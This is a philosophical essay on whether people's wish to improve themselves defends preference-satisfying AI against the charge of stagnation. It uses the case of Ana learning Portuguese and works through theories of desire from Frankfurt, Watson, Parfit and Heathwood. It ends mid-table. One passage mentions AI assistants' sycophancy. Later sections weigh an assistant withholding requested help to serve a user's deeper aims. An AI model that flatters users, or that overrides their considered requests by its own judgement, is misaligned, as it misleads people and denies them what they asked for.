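# The wish to improve oneself as a defence of preference-satisfying AI

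## The charge of stagnation and the reply that people want to grow

A preference-satisfying AI aims to bring about what the people it serves prefer. Developers of AI assistants have commercial reasons to build something close to this, because people adopt and keep products that do what they want. The aim is also morally attractive because it leaves people to judge for themselves what is good for them.

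Critics of preference-satisfying AI fear stagnation, in which people are safe and content but no longer develop their abilities, characters or ideas. Defenders commonly reply that people already want to learn, grow and face challenges. A person's wish to become more able, wiser or better is a preference like any other, even if the person doesn't act on it. An AI that honoured all of people's preferences would therefore help them grow. If the reply works, nobody has to choose between giving people what they want and helping them improve.

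### How satisfied wants could stop people developing

Suppose Ana wants to become fluent in Portuguese. Each evening she asks her AI assistant to write the messages she has to send in Portuguese. The messages are good and she is pleased with them. After a year she has sent several hundred and can hardly write one herself. Nothing went wrong on any particular evening, but by doing what she asked, the assistant removed her practice. People learn to write sentences by writing them badly, looking up the verb and trying again, even though this is tiresome.

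Critics generalise from cases like hers. They argue that people develop by dealing with difficulty, but often want the difficulty gone at the moment of choosing. The better an AI is at giving them what they want at that moment, the fewer chances to develop they will have.

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this charge in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, with companionship in mind more than language lessons. They quote a user of Replika, an app in which people design their own AI companion, who liked that a robot lacks a person's baggage and ego. They saw two dangers in such ease. The first is that people whose companions always agree with them have little reason to question their own assumptions. AI assistants may well behave like this, partly because developers tune them to keep users engaged and partly because language models tend to repeat back the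 answers users prefer, which is known as sycophancy. The second danger is that users who get used to relationships without resistance will expect the same of human beings, or will withdraw from them altogether.

In the same passage, Gabriel and colleagues argue that developers who look only at immediate preferences will never build the tool that would help users who want an assistant for self-improvement. They do not hold that every user should want one. They blame economic incentives and "oversimplified models of human beings", and they leave open whether an assistant should follow the preferences it infers or the user's long-term interests, which would sometimes mean challenging what the user believes and wants. They were forecasting a risk before most people had much experience of such assistants.

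Two years later the psychologists Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026), in *Against frictionless AI*, made the case more fully and extended it to intellectual work. They define friction as the difficulty a person experiences while pursuing a goal, often with frustration and corrective feedback. The effort of retrieving and reorganising information helps people understand and remember it. Effort also gives the result meaning. In research they cite, people demanded as much money for their own mediocre writing as for more polished prose by an AI. They also report that people who use AI recall their own work poorly, acquire fewer skills and do worse once the AI is gone, but they rely on a single preprint about essay writing for this. Their argument depends more on the research on effort and memory, which is much older than chatbots.

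In creative work, people may lose the chance to develop judgement. *What We Risk Losing When Creating Gets Easy* (2026) describes a designer who learns which lines work by sketching a layout, trying compositions and redrawing them many times. Someone who receives finished layouts does not learn this. Similarly, when Ana's assistant writes a message that is too formal for a friend, she cannot tell that it is.

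An obvious objection is that washing machines, power steering and spellcheckers also remove difficulty, and few people want to give them up. Zohar and colleagues raise it themselves and answer that AI is different because it targets intellectual and creative work, and because it removes much more difficulty. The first reason is weaker, since calculators took over intellectual work too. It matters more whether the difficulty was teaching anybody anything. Research they cite suggests that effort and meaning follow an upside-down U, in which too much effort overwhelms people, too little leaves them without the benefits, and a moderate amount serves them best. An assistant that takes a student from an idea to a finished essay removes that moderate effort as well as the kind of drudgery a washing machine removes.

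The charge therefore applies most strongly to people who have not yet acquired the skill in question, as Zohar and colleagues accept. A fluent speaker who lets an assistant draft her messages saves time and loses little, whereas Ana loses the practice she needs. Zohar and colleagues also think it would be cruel to withhold an AI companion from an 85-year-old widow with no family or friends, for whom the missing corrective feedback matters less than for an adolescent still learning how to make friends.

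Stagnation could also feel like progress. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (2025) recounts a study in which Deslauriers and colleagues found that students in active classes learned more but felt that they had learned less. The students mistook mental effort for a sign of failure and overestimated how effective smooth lectures were. An AI that adjusted its teaching to satisfy such students would give them more smooth lectures, which they would welcome even though they learned less from them.

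In the extreme form of the charge, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person at almost everything, becomes humanity's caretaker. It cures diseases, prevents wars and accidents, runs the economy and supplies whatever people ask for. People live long and pleasant lives but decide nothing important, because the caretaker decides better and faster, and they cannot end the arrangement if they come to dislike it. Powerlessness and stagnation are separate harms, since a person under such a caretaker could still master the cello, and a powerful person can stagnate. But each makes the other more likely, because people who decide nothing get little practice at deciding wisely, and people who have stopped developing are poorly placed to take back the power to decide. The reply that people want to grow addresses only the fear of stagnation. To address the fear of powerlessness,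 a defender would have to add that people also prefer to stay in control.

### The reply in five premises

*An immediate danger from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses the hope behind the reply. The writer, a professor, feels pulled between the liberal view that it is good for people to get more of whatever they want and the perfectionist view that it is good for them to get what helps them develop into better people. Ideally, the professor writes, the two would coincide because people would value their own development. If they do coincide, a preference-satisfying AI serves both sets of values. The professor has watched students hand their coursework to AI and doubts that the two coincide in practice.

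To get from that hope to the conclusion that a preference-satisfying AI would not leave people to stagnate, a defender needs five premises.

1. Most people want to learn, grow and face challenges. Few people share Ana's interest in Portuguese, but most would need to have some aspiration of the kind.
2. Those desires count, and they count for enough. Ana's wish to be fluent has to outweigh, on at least some evenings, her wish for a finished message.
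3. An assistant can detect them and act on them when a momentary want points the other way. A momentary want is what a person wants at the moment of choosing, such as a ready answer. Ana's assistant would have to recognise her wish to learn behind a request that would prevent her from learning.
4. They last. If years of finished messages wear away Ana's interest in the language, an AI that follows her preferences will stop helping her learn it, and by its own standard it will be right to stop.
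5. Serving them yields real development. Ana has to end up able to write and speak, and a pleasant sense of progress would not do.

The reply fails if any one of its five premises fails. Suppose that Ana does want to be fluent, that this wish should take priority, and that the assistant recognises it and starts coaching her. If the wish then fades, the assistant no longer has a preference for growth to satisfy. If the wish lasts but the coaching leaves her unable to write without help, she has not grown, even though the assistant acted on her preference for growth. The premises may also be unlikely to all hold even if each is likely. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, independently of the others, should give all five together about 33 per cent.

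The premises depend on one another. *The Effortless Trap* (2026) offers some encouragement about real development, since the same AI tool can help a student build a skill or do the work for them, depending on when in the learning it is used. It proposes protecting the student's hard first attempt and a final test without help, allowing AI with safeguards in between, and opening the tool fully once the student has shown competence. Ana would write her own message first and get comments on it, and the assistant would draft for her only once she was fluent. But this works only if the assistant withholds what she asks for each evening, so a good teaching method can't help her unless the assistant can also tell that she wants to be taught.

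Zohar and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which AI replaces effort, the motivation that effort sustains declines, and people come to depend on AI even more. If this is right, an assistant that misreads Ana's aspiration for long enough may cause her to lose it.

A premise of the reply can also be true of only some people, or of only some parts of life, such as learning languages but not friendship. A preference-satisfying AI would then help some people grow while others stagnated. Even if the reply fails, that does not prove the charge of stagnation. People might keep developing because their schools or jobs required it, whatever their assistants did.

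### What Ana prefers

The reply speaks of honouring people's preferences, and in Ana's case that word covers several things that disagree with each other.

A stated preference is what a person says they prefer. Ana tells her friends that she wants to become fluent, and she told the assistant the same when she started using it. Her nightly request is also a stated preference, so her stated preferences conflict even without considering her behaviour. What people say also depends on the question. Zohar and colleagues cite research on ordinary ideas of the good life in which people said they preferred ease but consistently rated lives of effortful engagement as more desirable and morally better.

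A revealed preference is what a person's choices suggest they prefer. Ana took the finished message on all thirty evenings, which suggests that she prefers finished messages to practice. Economists and engineers like this kind of evidence because people have to give something up when they choose, but not when they merely say what they want. In Ana's case the evidence is weaker than it looks. If her only alternative was an hour alone with a dictionary, her choices do not show what she would have done had the assistant offered to correct a draft. Each evening's practice would also have been unpleasant and brought her only slightly closer to fluency, so she could postpone it with almost no effect on her goal, and then postpone it again the next day. According to Gabriel and colleagues, technologies that meet people's short-term wants, as expressed in revealed preferences, attract users easily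 but may still serve them badly over time.

A reflective preference is what a person would endorse after informed and unhurried thought. To be informed, Ana would need to know how little she learns from reading messages that the assistant wrote, how many evenings fluency takes, and what else she could do with those evenings. Nobody can observe a reflective preference directly. Ana's friends and her assistant can guess at hers, but she mostly hasn't done the thinking that would settle it.

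Defenders of the reply usually need to appeal to reflective preferences. An AI that followed only Ana's choices would go on writing her messages, and the critics would be right about her. An AI that strictly followed her declared goal would set her exercises even on evenings when she is ill or a friend needs an answer within a minute. Reflection seems the natural way to choose between the two, but it need not lead to growth. Ana might think carefully and conclude that she cares about keeping in touch with people, and that fluency, though a pleasant idea, is not worth three years of evenings. An assistant that respected this conclusion would go back to writing her messages, and she would have no grounds for complaint.

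### Temptation or indifference

The professor's students raise the same difficulty as Ana. *An immediate danger from AI* gives two possible explanations for why they hand their coursework to a machine. The harsher one is that they do not care enough about education, and that many, perhaps most, would rather have an instant fake credential and spend their time on other things. The kinder one is that they do value education but give in to temptation. In that case they have what philosophers call a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have, but their wish to be done with the essay is stronger. One possible reason is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits.

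Each reading weakens a different part of the reply. If the students are giving in to temptation, the premise that people want to grow still holds, but defenders of the reply must show that this wish should prevail and that an assistant can recognise it. If the students do not care enough, an assistant that did their coursework for them would be serving them correctly. Making it better at reading their preferences would not help, because it would only detect their indifference more reliably.

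Behaviour alone seldom shows whether someone who takes the easy path is acting against a wish to improve. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) reports an experiment in which 297 people wrote briefs with AI help and could earn a bonus for the best ones. Even so, 119 of them, or 40 per cent, met the researchers' criterion for copying the text of the task into their prompts, which left the AI to specify the work as well as produce it. The researchers grant that this may partly reflect the people they recruited. The result shows a strong pull towards the easy path, but it does not show that these people were acting against any aspiration, since people taking part in a study have no particular reason to want to become good at writing briefs, and the bonus rewarded the quality of the brief rather than learning.

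Educators tend to assume that some students have a purpose in their learning and others do not. Bowdoin College's *Convenient AI and Higher Ed* describes AI as a possible boon for the first group and an "endless temptation" for the second. Its remedy is to persuade students that the work is worth the effort. This means giving them an aspiration they do not yet have, which a preference-satisfying AI is not designed to do.

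The professor concedes that nobody can observe a student's true values directly, but suggests some signs that a student is giving in to temptation. Such students might feel guilty or conflicted, or agree on reflection that a real education would be better for them. They might also accept changes to their courses that removed the temptation. Someone could test Ana in a similar way by asking her, on a free afternoon, whether she would like the assistant to stop writing whole messages for her. A yes would be some evidence that she has been yielding to temptation, although agreeing to a rule in the afternoon is much easier than keeping it that evening.

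The post also mentions students who value education but feel they can't risk their careers on it while most of their classmates seem to be cheating. These students need not be weak or indifferent. They would like everyone to stop cheating at the same time, but an assistant that serves one student at a time cannot arrange that, however well it understands what the student wants.

The professor enjoys thinking and writing and feels no urge to hand them over to AI, but suspects that academics are unusual in this. Most people who write about AI and human growth are academics or do similar work, and their confidence that everybody wants to grow may come partly from spending time with people like themselves.

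## Why desires about one's own desires might count for more

Even if most people want to grow, a defender of the reply has to explain why Ana's wish to be fluent should prevail over the request she makes each evening. The request is sincere, and when she makes it she may want the finished message far more than to practise. Philosophers have given two main reasons for favouring the wish. One is that people take sides among their own desires, and the desires they side with are more truly theirs. The other is that someone who forms a preference about their whole life, or a large part of it, has already taken their smaller wants into account.

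### Frankfurt's orders of desire

Harry Frankfurt developed the idea of taking sides in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, a 1971 essay that Gary Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. He asked what distinguishes persons from other creatures. Many animals have desires and make choices, and some appear to deliberate. Frankfurt thought only human beings also want to have different desires.

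A first-order desire is a desire for something other than a desire, such as to rest or to speak Portuguese. People may have such a desire without feeling anything, without knowing it, or while wanting something else much more. Frankfurt uses the word "will" for the desire that moves a person "all the way to action".

A second-order desire is a desire about which desires to have. Frankfurt gives the example of a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what their craving was like. The physician wants to desire the drug, but he does not want to take it, and he might sensibly make sure he couldn't. At present he may have no desire for the drug at all.

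A second-order volition is a desire to be moved to act by a particular first-order desire. Frankfurt's example is a man who wants to act on his desire to concentrate on his work. He must already have some desire to concentrate, since that is the desire he wants to act on. If he goes home early instead, he does something he wants to do, but he acts on a desire he would rather not act on.

For Frankfurt, having second-order volitions is what makes someone a person. He calls a creature without them a "wanton". Animals and very young children are wantons, and most adults act wantonly some of the time. A wanton can be clever and plan carefully how to get what it wants, but it never asks whether it wants to act on those desires.

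Frankfurt illustrates the difference with drug addicts who all have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain. He wants to act on the desire to refrain and struggles to do so, but always fails. The wanton addict may feel the same conflict but doesn't care which desire he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade.

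Frankfurt's addicts all take the drug, but he thinks only the unwilling addict can say that a force other than his own made him do it. The unwilling addict has sided with his desire not to take the drug, which makes that desire more truly his own, and has withdrawn from his desire to take it. The willing addict could not have resisted either, but he takes the drug freely because he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him.

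### Three things Ana might want

The reply that people want to grow often runs together several desires that Frankfurt's terms keep apart.

| What Ana might want | Kind of desire | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| To be fluent in Portuguese | Long-term first-order desire | Being able to speak and write it, however she got there |
| To enjoy practising | Second-order desire | A liking for practice, whether or not she practises tonight |
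| Her wish to practise to win tonight | Second-order volition | Practising tonight because she wants to |

Wanting to be fluent is a desire about Portuguese. It looks more reflective than wanting a finished message because its goal is distant, but being long-term does not make a desire second-order. A wanton could want to be fluent, draw up a three-year plan, and still not care whether the desire to follow it or the desire to be lazy that evening prevailed. Ana could want to be fluent while hoping never to practise, as many people want to be fit without wanting to exercise.

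Ana's wish to enjoy practising is a desire about her own motives, since people who enjoy practising want to do it. But that wish need not make her want to practise tonight. She may like the idea of being someone who loves languages and still prefer to have this evening's message done for her, much as the physician wants to crave the drug without taking it.

She opposes her own request only if she wants her desire to practise to prevail tonight. In that case she resembles the unwilling addict, except that she can resist. If she wants both fluency and finished messages but has no preference about which desire prevails, she resembles the wanton. If she is glad to rely on the assistant and would be sorry to stop wanting to, she resembles the willing addict. She would send the assistant the same request in all three cases.

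These desires also call for different kinds of help. Any good method of teaching Portuguese would serve the wish to be fluent, and an effortless one would serve it best. To serve the wish to enjoy practising, the assistant would have to help change what Ana likes. *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* describes a man, Hansel, who wants to want to work when he is at work. This second-order desire is too weak to make him want to work, so he undergoes conditioning, which gives him the motivation. Ana might similarly ask the assistant to make practice more enjoyable for her. To serve her second-order volition, the assistant might simply decline to write the message.

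Defenders of the reply therefore can't conclude directly from people's desire to learn that an assistant should favour learning over their requests. A student who values education but hands in machine-written coursework may simply want two incompatible things. Someone who says "I'd like to speak Portuguese" hasn't yet said whether that desire should give way to the desire to rest when they're tired.

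### Whether the higher desire has more authority

Suppose Ana does want her wish to practise to prevail over her desire for a finished message. On Frankfurt's account, the desire for the message is then something like an outside force, and an assistant that resisted it would be taking her side. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, much of the appeal of the theories that Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin put forward in the 1970s is that they give a reason to protect choices that express a person's values, even unwise ones. They also give a reason to protect a choice less when a weak-willed person makes it against both their judgement and their wish to do otherwise.

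Frankfurt, however, was explaining what makes people free, not what makes their lives go well. A desire could be more truly Ana's own without its satisfaction doing her more good. He also did not think that second-order volitions had to be wise or moral. In a footnote to the essay, he allows that people may form them capriciously, without seriously considering what is at stake.

The best-known objection is that these desires have no special authority even over the person who has them. As Watson argued in *Free Agency* (1975), second-order volitions are themselves only desires, and adding them to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". Suppose Ana wants her wish to practise to win, but also thinks she is too hard on herself and wants her wish to rest to win. Her second-order volitions now conflict too, and nothing at that level settles the conflict. She could form a third-order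 desire about which volition should prevail, but she could form a rival to that too. She might even not care which volition won, in which case she would be a wanton one level up.

Frankfurt saw that people could keep forming higher and higher desires, with only common sense and "a saving fatigue" to stop them. In 1971 he answered that a person can end the series by making a decisive commitment. Someone who wants without reservation to act on the desire to concentrate has thereby decided that there are no further questions to ask. Watson found this arbitrary, since it amounts to refusing to go any higher. And if commitment gives a desire its special standing, higher-order desires aren't needed to explain that standing, because people can commit themselves directly to a course of action, such as practising.

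In a later essay, *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, Frankfurt tried to show that stopping need not be arbitrary. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, people commit themselves decisively when they do so without reservation and see no reason to deliberate further. They may be mistaken, as may anyone who deliberates. Frankfurt compares this to arithmetic, where someone who has checked a sum and found no error can reasonably stop checking. The comparison fits people who are unsure what to conclude. But Ana may be quite sure that she ought to practise and still not want to, and further checking would not remove her reluctance.

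Frankfurt later added the idea of satisfaction, which is roughly the absence of any restless wish to change how one's desires stand. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, counts it among several ideas that Frankfurt introduced to stop the regress, and doubts that they succeed. Satisfaction does have one advantage over a further desire, because an absence of restlessness doesn't need a higher desire to endorse it. But it is an awkward standard for answering the charge of stagnation, because the people critics worry about are content. If Ana stopped minding that she couldn't write Portuguese, she would easily meet the standard.

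Scanlon noticed on rereading Frankfurt's essays that their emphasis had shifted over twenty-five years. The early ones are about when a desire is someone's own, and the later ones treat wholeheartedness as an ideal of psychic health. Ana might well be healthier if she were less divided, but she could achieve that by giving up Portuguese as well as by practising gladly. Some critics also doubt the ideal itself. The encyclopedia cites Edwina Barvosa-Carter, who regards ambivalence as inescapable for many people who have inherited conflicting traditions and commitments.

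Frankfurt's structure is also compatible with manipulation. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, whose rulers have conditioned them to like their lot, might have second-order volitions that govern what they do. If they might, an AI could also bring its users into perfect agreement with themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that, on strict versions of such theories, it makes no difference where people's higher-order attitudes came from or whether those attitudes are well informed.

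Other philosophers ask how a desire came about or how well it holds up under examination. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes these "procedural" theories, which it associates with Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele, from "structural" ones like Frankfurt's. The idea of a reflective preference belongs with the procedural theories, because such a preference gets its authority from the quality of the thinking behind it. Ana's preferences about Portuguese can have that authority as easily as her preferences about her own desires can.

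### Valuing something and wanting it

Watson's own proposal, in *Free Agency*, starts from the difference between wanting something and thinking it good. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Neither sees anything good in what they want. More often, people see some good in what they want, but want it more strongly than they value it. Their values are the aims and principles they would say make up a good life, when calm and not deceiving themselves.

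On this view, people mostly ask what is worth doing rather than which of their desires they should act on. If Ana concludes that talking to her Portuguese friends is worth some tiresome evenings of practice, she will also want her desire to practise to be the one she acts on. But her judgement about the friends and the language comes first, and this second-order volition matters because of it.

Watson's account suits defenders of the reply better than Frankfurt's does. They can say that aspirations deserve extra weight when they express what people value, without having to show that people have views about their own desires. But they must then distinguish values from mere wants, which Watson concedes is difficult. People tend to pursue both what they value and what they merely want, so we often can't tell the two apart from behaviour. Watson also points out that a desire can affect someone's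 judgement while it lasts. Late in the evening Ana may sincerely say that Portuguese isn't worth her time, though she thought it was at lunch and will think so again at breakfast.

Guilt does not settle the matter either. The professor whose students hand their coursework to AI took guilt as a possible sign that they were giving in to temptation. But Watson observes that people can feel guilty about breaking rules they no longer believe in. Someone brought up to think that divorce is always wrong may dread it while seeing no reason to stay married. People express such attitudes in the language of values, but their own judgement does not support them. If Ana's parents admired people who spoke foreign languages, her guilt about Portuguese may have more to do with her parents' views than with anything she cares about.

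### When the reflective wish is the alien one

Teaching notes on Frankfurt from Pomona College ask students to imagine someone who would be freer acting on first-order desires that person wishes they didn't have. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly offered a case of this kind, which *acting rationally* (2019) recounts. Emily is studying for a doctorate in chemistry and thinks she ought to finish it, but she has become dissatisfied and unmotivated. She has good reasons to feel this way, since her talents lie elsewhere and the programme does not fit her interests, but she doesn't consider them when she deliberates. One day she quits on impulse and calls herself irrational for it. Years later, settled in another job, she understands why she was unhappy. Arpaly thinks Emily was more rational in quitting than she would have been in staying, even though quitting went against her best judgement.

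One objection is that Emily was merely lucky, because she could not have acted for reasons she didn't know she had. Arpaly replies that people often respond to reasons without deliberating. For example, tennis players return a serve brilliantly without having had time to think about it. People also change their minds after long exposure to evidence they never consciously weighed, which she calls "dawning". She does not advise anyone to act against their best judgement. Nobody could follow such advice, because a person who decided to quit would already have changed their judgement.

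Arpaly had earlier made a related argument about character with Timothy Schroeder in *Praise, blame and the whole self* (1999), which discusses people who do the right thing while believing it is wrong. Their example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he has learned to think he ought to turn Jim in. If Huck's real self is the part of him that reflects and endorses, helping Jim was a lapse, but Arpaly and Schroeder think he deserves praise for it. In their view, praise and blame depend on how well the beliefs and desires behind an action are integrated into the person's whole character, meaning how deep they are and how little they conflict with other deep beliefs and desires.

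Readers disagree about whether the novel supports this. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that, read carefully, it does not. The philosophical point could be right even if the example is bad, and others have taken it up. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* names David Shoemaker and Chandra Sripada among those who think that motives a person doesn't endorse can reveal what the person really cares about.

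Ana's wish to be fluent might be like Emily's wish to finish. Perhaps she announced it when she was about to move to Lisbon, the move fell through, and the exercises now bore her because she no longer has a use for the language. An assistant that always favoured what she said in her thoughtful moments would then keep her at something she had good reason to drop.

Ana's reluctance is poor evidence of this by itself. Emily's dissatisfaction grew until she could no longer cope with it, and it responded to real features of her work. Ana's reluctance appears when she is tired and may be gone by morning. If she listens to Portuguese songs unprompted, misses her friends' jokes and minds missing them, her wish for fluency is well integrated in Arpaly and Schroeder's sense, and her evening laziness is what doesn't fit. If she is bored even on a free afternoon with a good teacher, and nothing else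 she does is connected with the language, the wish she announced looks like the poorly integrated one. Defenders of the reply can accept this, but they then have to give up the rule that the reflective desire always takes priority.

### How a sum of small wants outweighs a large one

Besides taking sides among desires, one can rank them by measuring how strong they are and adding them up. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, examined theories on which people's lives go better the more their desires are fulfilled. On the versions he calls summative, each fulfilled desire gets a positive number and each unfulfilled desire a negative one, in proportion to its intensity. The life with the highest total is best for the person who lives it.

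Parfit argues against these theories by imagining that he is about to inject you with an addictive drug. From then on you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful in itself, but the desire becomes very painful if you go without for an hour. He promises you ample supplies for life, and you will spend the rest of each day as you do now. Most people would rather not become addicted on these terms. If they did, they would go on regretting it, though less intensely than they wanted each morning's injection.

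Parfit gives no figures, but invented ones show what happens in the sum. Let each morning's desire have a strength of 10 and let the addiction last forty years, which is 14,600 mornings. Meeting the desire every time contributes

10 × 14,600 = 146,000.

Suppose the lasting preference not to be addicted has a strength of 1,000, a hundred times that of any single craving. Frustrating it subtracts 1,000, so life with the drug scores 145,000. Life without the drug fulfils the lasting preference and contains no cravings, so it scores 1,000. The addicted life has the higher score from the 201st morning onward.

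Counting the lasting preference again each day helps only if it is strong enough. At a strength of 4 a day, it would subtract 58,400 from the addicted life's total and add the same amount to the other's, but the addicted life would still have the higher total, at 87,600 to 58,400. On these figures, the preference would have to be half as strong as the craving for the totals to be equal. A summative theory therefore implies that Parfit does you a great favour by making you an addict. He finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree when the injections give no pleasure and fulfil only desires that he created.

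An assistant that worked in this way would treat Ana much as Parfit treats his victim. Suppose its developers built it to maximise the total strength of the requests it satisfies minus the total strength of the desires it frustrates. Each evening's wish for a finished message has a strength of 4, and three years contain about 1,100 evenings. Her wish to be fluent has a strength of 1,000, which is 250 times that of any one request. Writing every message scores 4,400 − 1,000 = 3,400, while coaching her instead scores 1,000 − 4,400 = −3,400. The assistant would therefore write the messages unless her wish to be fluent were more than 4.4 times as strong.

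Such an assistant would also score higher if Ana made more requests or more urgent ones. Once she could no longer write Portuguese herself, she would want each message more, so each would add more to the total. This would follow from how the assistant calculates the total, even if nobody intended it.

Adding up desires does not always favour the easy path, however. Parfit insists that these theories should also count the desires people would have had if they had lived differently. A fluent Ana might have one conversation in Portuguese a week for thirty years and want each with a strength of 5. Those 1,560 conversations add 7,800 to the total for the life in which she learned, raising it to 4,400, above the 3,400 for the life of finished messages. But she would have these conversations without the assistant, so if it counts only what she asks it for, its total will leave out the benefits of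 having learned.

### Preferences about a life as a whole

Parfit's own remedy is to stop adding up small desires and appeal only to global preferences, which are preferences about one's whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. In the addiction case you would prefer not to be an addict, both beforehand and afterwards, and on a global theory that settles the question. The morning cravings don't count separately, because you have already considered them in forming your preference.

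Parfit supports this with a choice between fifty years full of happiness, achievement and love, and an indefinitely long life that is always barely worth living, with a few small pleasures a day. If each extra day adds a little to the total, enough of them must outweigh the fifty years. Parfit does not believe that the long, drab life would be better, and he thinks he would globally prefer the short one. In its extreme form, the stagnation charge concerns a life somewhat like the drab one but more pleasant, in which each day satisfies people's wants but the whole amounts to less than they would have chosen.

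A global preference has a better claim to priority than a second-order desire. Watson could say that a second-order desire is just another desire in the conflict. Ana's preference is more like a judgement about the conflict, but only if she formed it by comparing three years of practice, including the tiresome evenings, with three years of finished messages. When she told her friends that she wanted to be fluent, she may have pictured herself chatting in a café and given no thought to the verbs. A wish like that is about her future but isn't a judgement about it as a whole, so Parfit's argument doesn't support treating every stated aspiration as a global preference.

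People may also prefer whichever life they end up with. Parfit imagines an evening when he could go to a party or stay at home with *King Lear*, and would not regret either choice. He suggests comparing how glad he would be in each case. If the party would leave him mildly glad and the play very glad, the play gives him the better evening. By this test, even if Ana was content after three years of finished messages, one would have to ask whether a fluent Ana would have been gladder.

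A simpler remedy than global preferences would be to ignore any desire that people would prefer not to have. Addicts would rather not have their cravings, so the cravings would not be counted. An assistant could apply the same rule to Ana's evening requests once she had said that she wished she didn't want finished messages. Parfit rejects the rule because it implies that being in agony could not be bad for people. People in great pain intensely want not to be in that state. They would also prefer not to have this desire, since the state wouldn't be painful if they didn't mind it, so the rule would ignore the desire.

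The objection matters in practice. Suppose Ana is practising the subjunctive with a migraine and longs to stop, but wishes she didn't. An assistant that discarded every desire its users disowned would treat her distress as an error and continue the lesson. Wanting to be rid of a desire sometimes shows that the desire doesn't matter, but it may equally show that something is hurting the person.

### The case for counting small desires too

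Chris Heathwood thinks that Parfit gave up on small desires too quickly. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) counts local desires as well as global ones and first-order desires as well as second-order ones. But he distinguishes two senses of wanting. People want something in a behavioural sense if they are disposed to try to get it. They want it in a fuller sense if it attracts them, so that they look forward to it with some pleasure or enthusiasm. He argues that only desires of the fuller sort make people better off when they are satisfied.

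Heathwood applies this to Parfit's addict. If the addict injects the drug each morning without enthusiasm, like a man in a strange state that makes him turn on every radio he sees, the injections do him no good. If the drug really appeals to him, Heathwood accepts that he benefits, even if he wishes he were not addicted. Heathwood thinks the case sounds worse than it is, because Parfit has removed everything that makes addiction harmful. The dose never rises, supplies never run out, and the habit takes nothing from the rest of life. On this view, introducing someone to the drug is more like introducing them to a new food or hobby that they come to love.

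Heathwood also argues that a theory limited to people's overall preferences makes self-sacrifice look like self-interest. He imagines someone who diverts a runaway trolley away from five workers and onto himself. The person prefers this outcome to any other, but it is surely not the best one for him. Counting all the later desires he would have lived to satisfy easily explains why. But that requires adding up desires over a life, the method Parfit's addiction case was meant to discredit. Heathwood thinks a theory that counts only real attraction can deal with both cases.

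Ana's pleasure in a well-written message is real, and a theory that excluded it because it concerned only one evening would leave out much of what makes ordinary life good. But if she now presses the button out of habit, asking for the thirtieth message is not enough to make it good for her.

Her aspiration has to pass the same test. Heathwood discusses a smoker who spends a month resisting cigarettes. At every moment he does what he most wants in the behavioural sense, which is not to smoke, but the month is miserable because he is attracted to smoking. Evenings that Ana spends practising out of sheer resolve may likewise be bad in themselves and worthwhile only for what comes later. If the prospect of speaking Portuguese never excites her, and she pursues it because she thinks an educated person should, then on this view becoming fluent would not by itself benefit her. Many of the improvements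 people say they want may be of this dutiful kind.

Parfit's defence of the harmless addiction does not extend to Ana's finished messages, because his drug leaves the rest of the day as it was, while the messages replace practice that might have led to years of conversation. Someone who counts every desire that involves real attraction can still conclude that Ana would be better off learning, if they also count the attractions of the life she is missing. But they would have to weigh one set of desires against the other. Her wish to grow would not take priority over her wish for an easy evening just because it was reflective or concerned her life as a whole.

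### A considered preference for comfort

Suppose Ana concludes, on reflection, that fluency is not worth the evenings it takes, and that she would rather have a comfortable life for the next forty years. This preference is global and well informed. She may also be glad to have the desires that go with it, as the willing addict is. She may value a life of ease in Watson's sense, and the preference may fit the rest of her character as well as Arpaly and Schroeder require. Each of these accounts would then favour writing the messages.

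None of them requires people's higher or deeper desires to be for growth. Frankfurt allows a second-order volition to have any grounds, and Parfit recognises that preferences about a whole life can be for almost anything. He discusses the philosopher John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass in different lawns. The man knows he could make great progress in a useful part of applied mathematics, but he would still rather count grass. If what is best for people is whatever they would prefer about their own lives when fully informed, it could be best for him to go on counting.

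Those who can't accept this may turn to what Parfit calls an objective list theory, on which certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. He suggests that the list might include knowledge and the development of one's abilities. They can then say that Ana is making a mistake, however carefully she thought. But an AI that acted on the list against her considered preference would no longer be a preference-satisfying AI, and the reply was supposed to show that a preference-satisfying AI is enough.

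Defenders might answer that the grass-counter is imaginary, and that real people who knew the facts would always prefer something good for them. Parfit thinks this answer is inadequate, because anyone who admits that the imagined man's preference could be bad for him has given up the theory that preferences determine what is good. The answer is even weaker in Ana's case, because real people do want comfortable lives, and some have chosen them after thinking hard about how to live.

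## How many people want to learn, grow and be challenged

The reply's first premise, that most people want to learn, grow and face challenges, is an empirical claim, so a defender needs better evidence for it than their own impression. Some evidence comes from studies of what people want from AI, and some from psychologists who have asked people whether they want to change themselves.

### What 80,508 people wanted from AI

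The largest study of the first kind is *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the AI assistant Claude. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview about AI, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. A version of Claude asked a fixed list of questions and chose follow-up questions based on the answers. Anthropic had earlier tested this method on 1,250 professionals.

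The main question to interviewees was what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Claude then classified each interview by the one thing the person seemed to want most. About 1 per cent of people did not express a wish.

| Main wish | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
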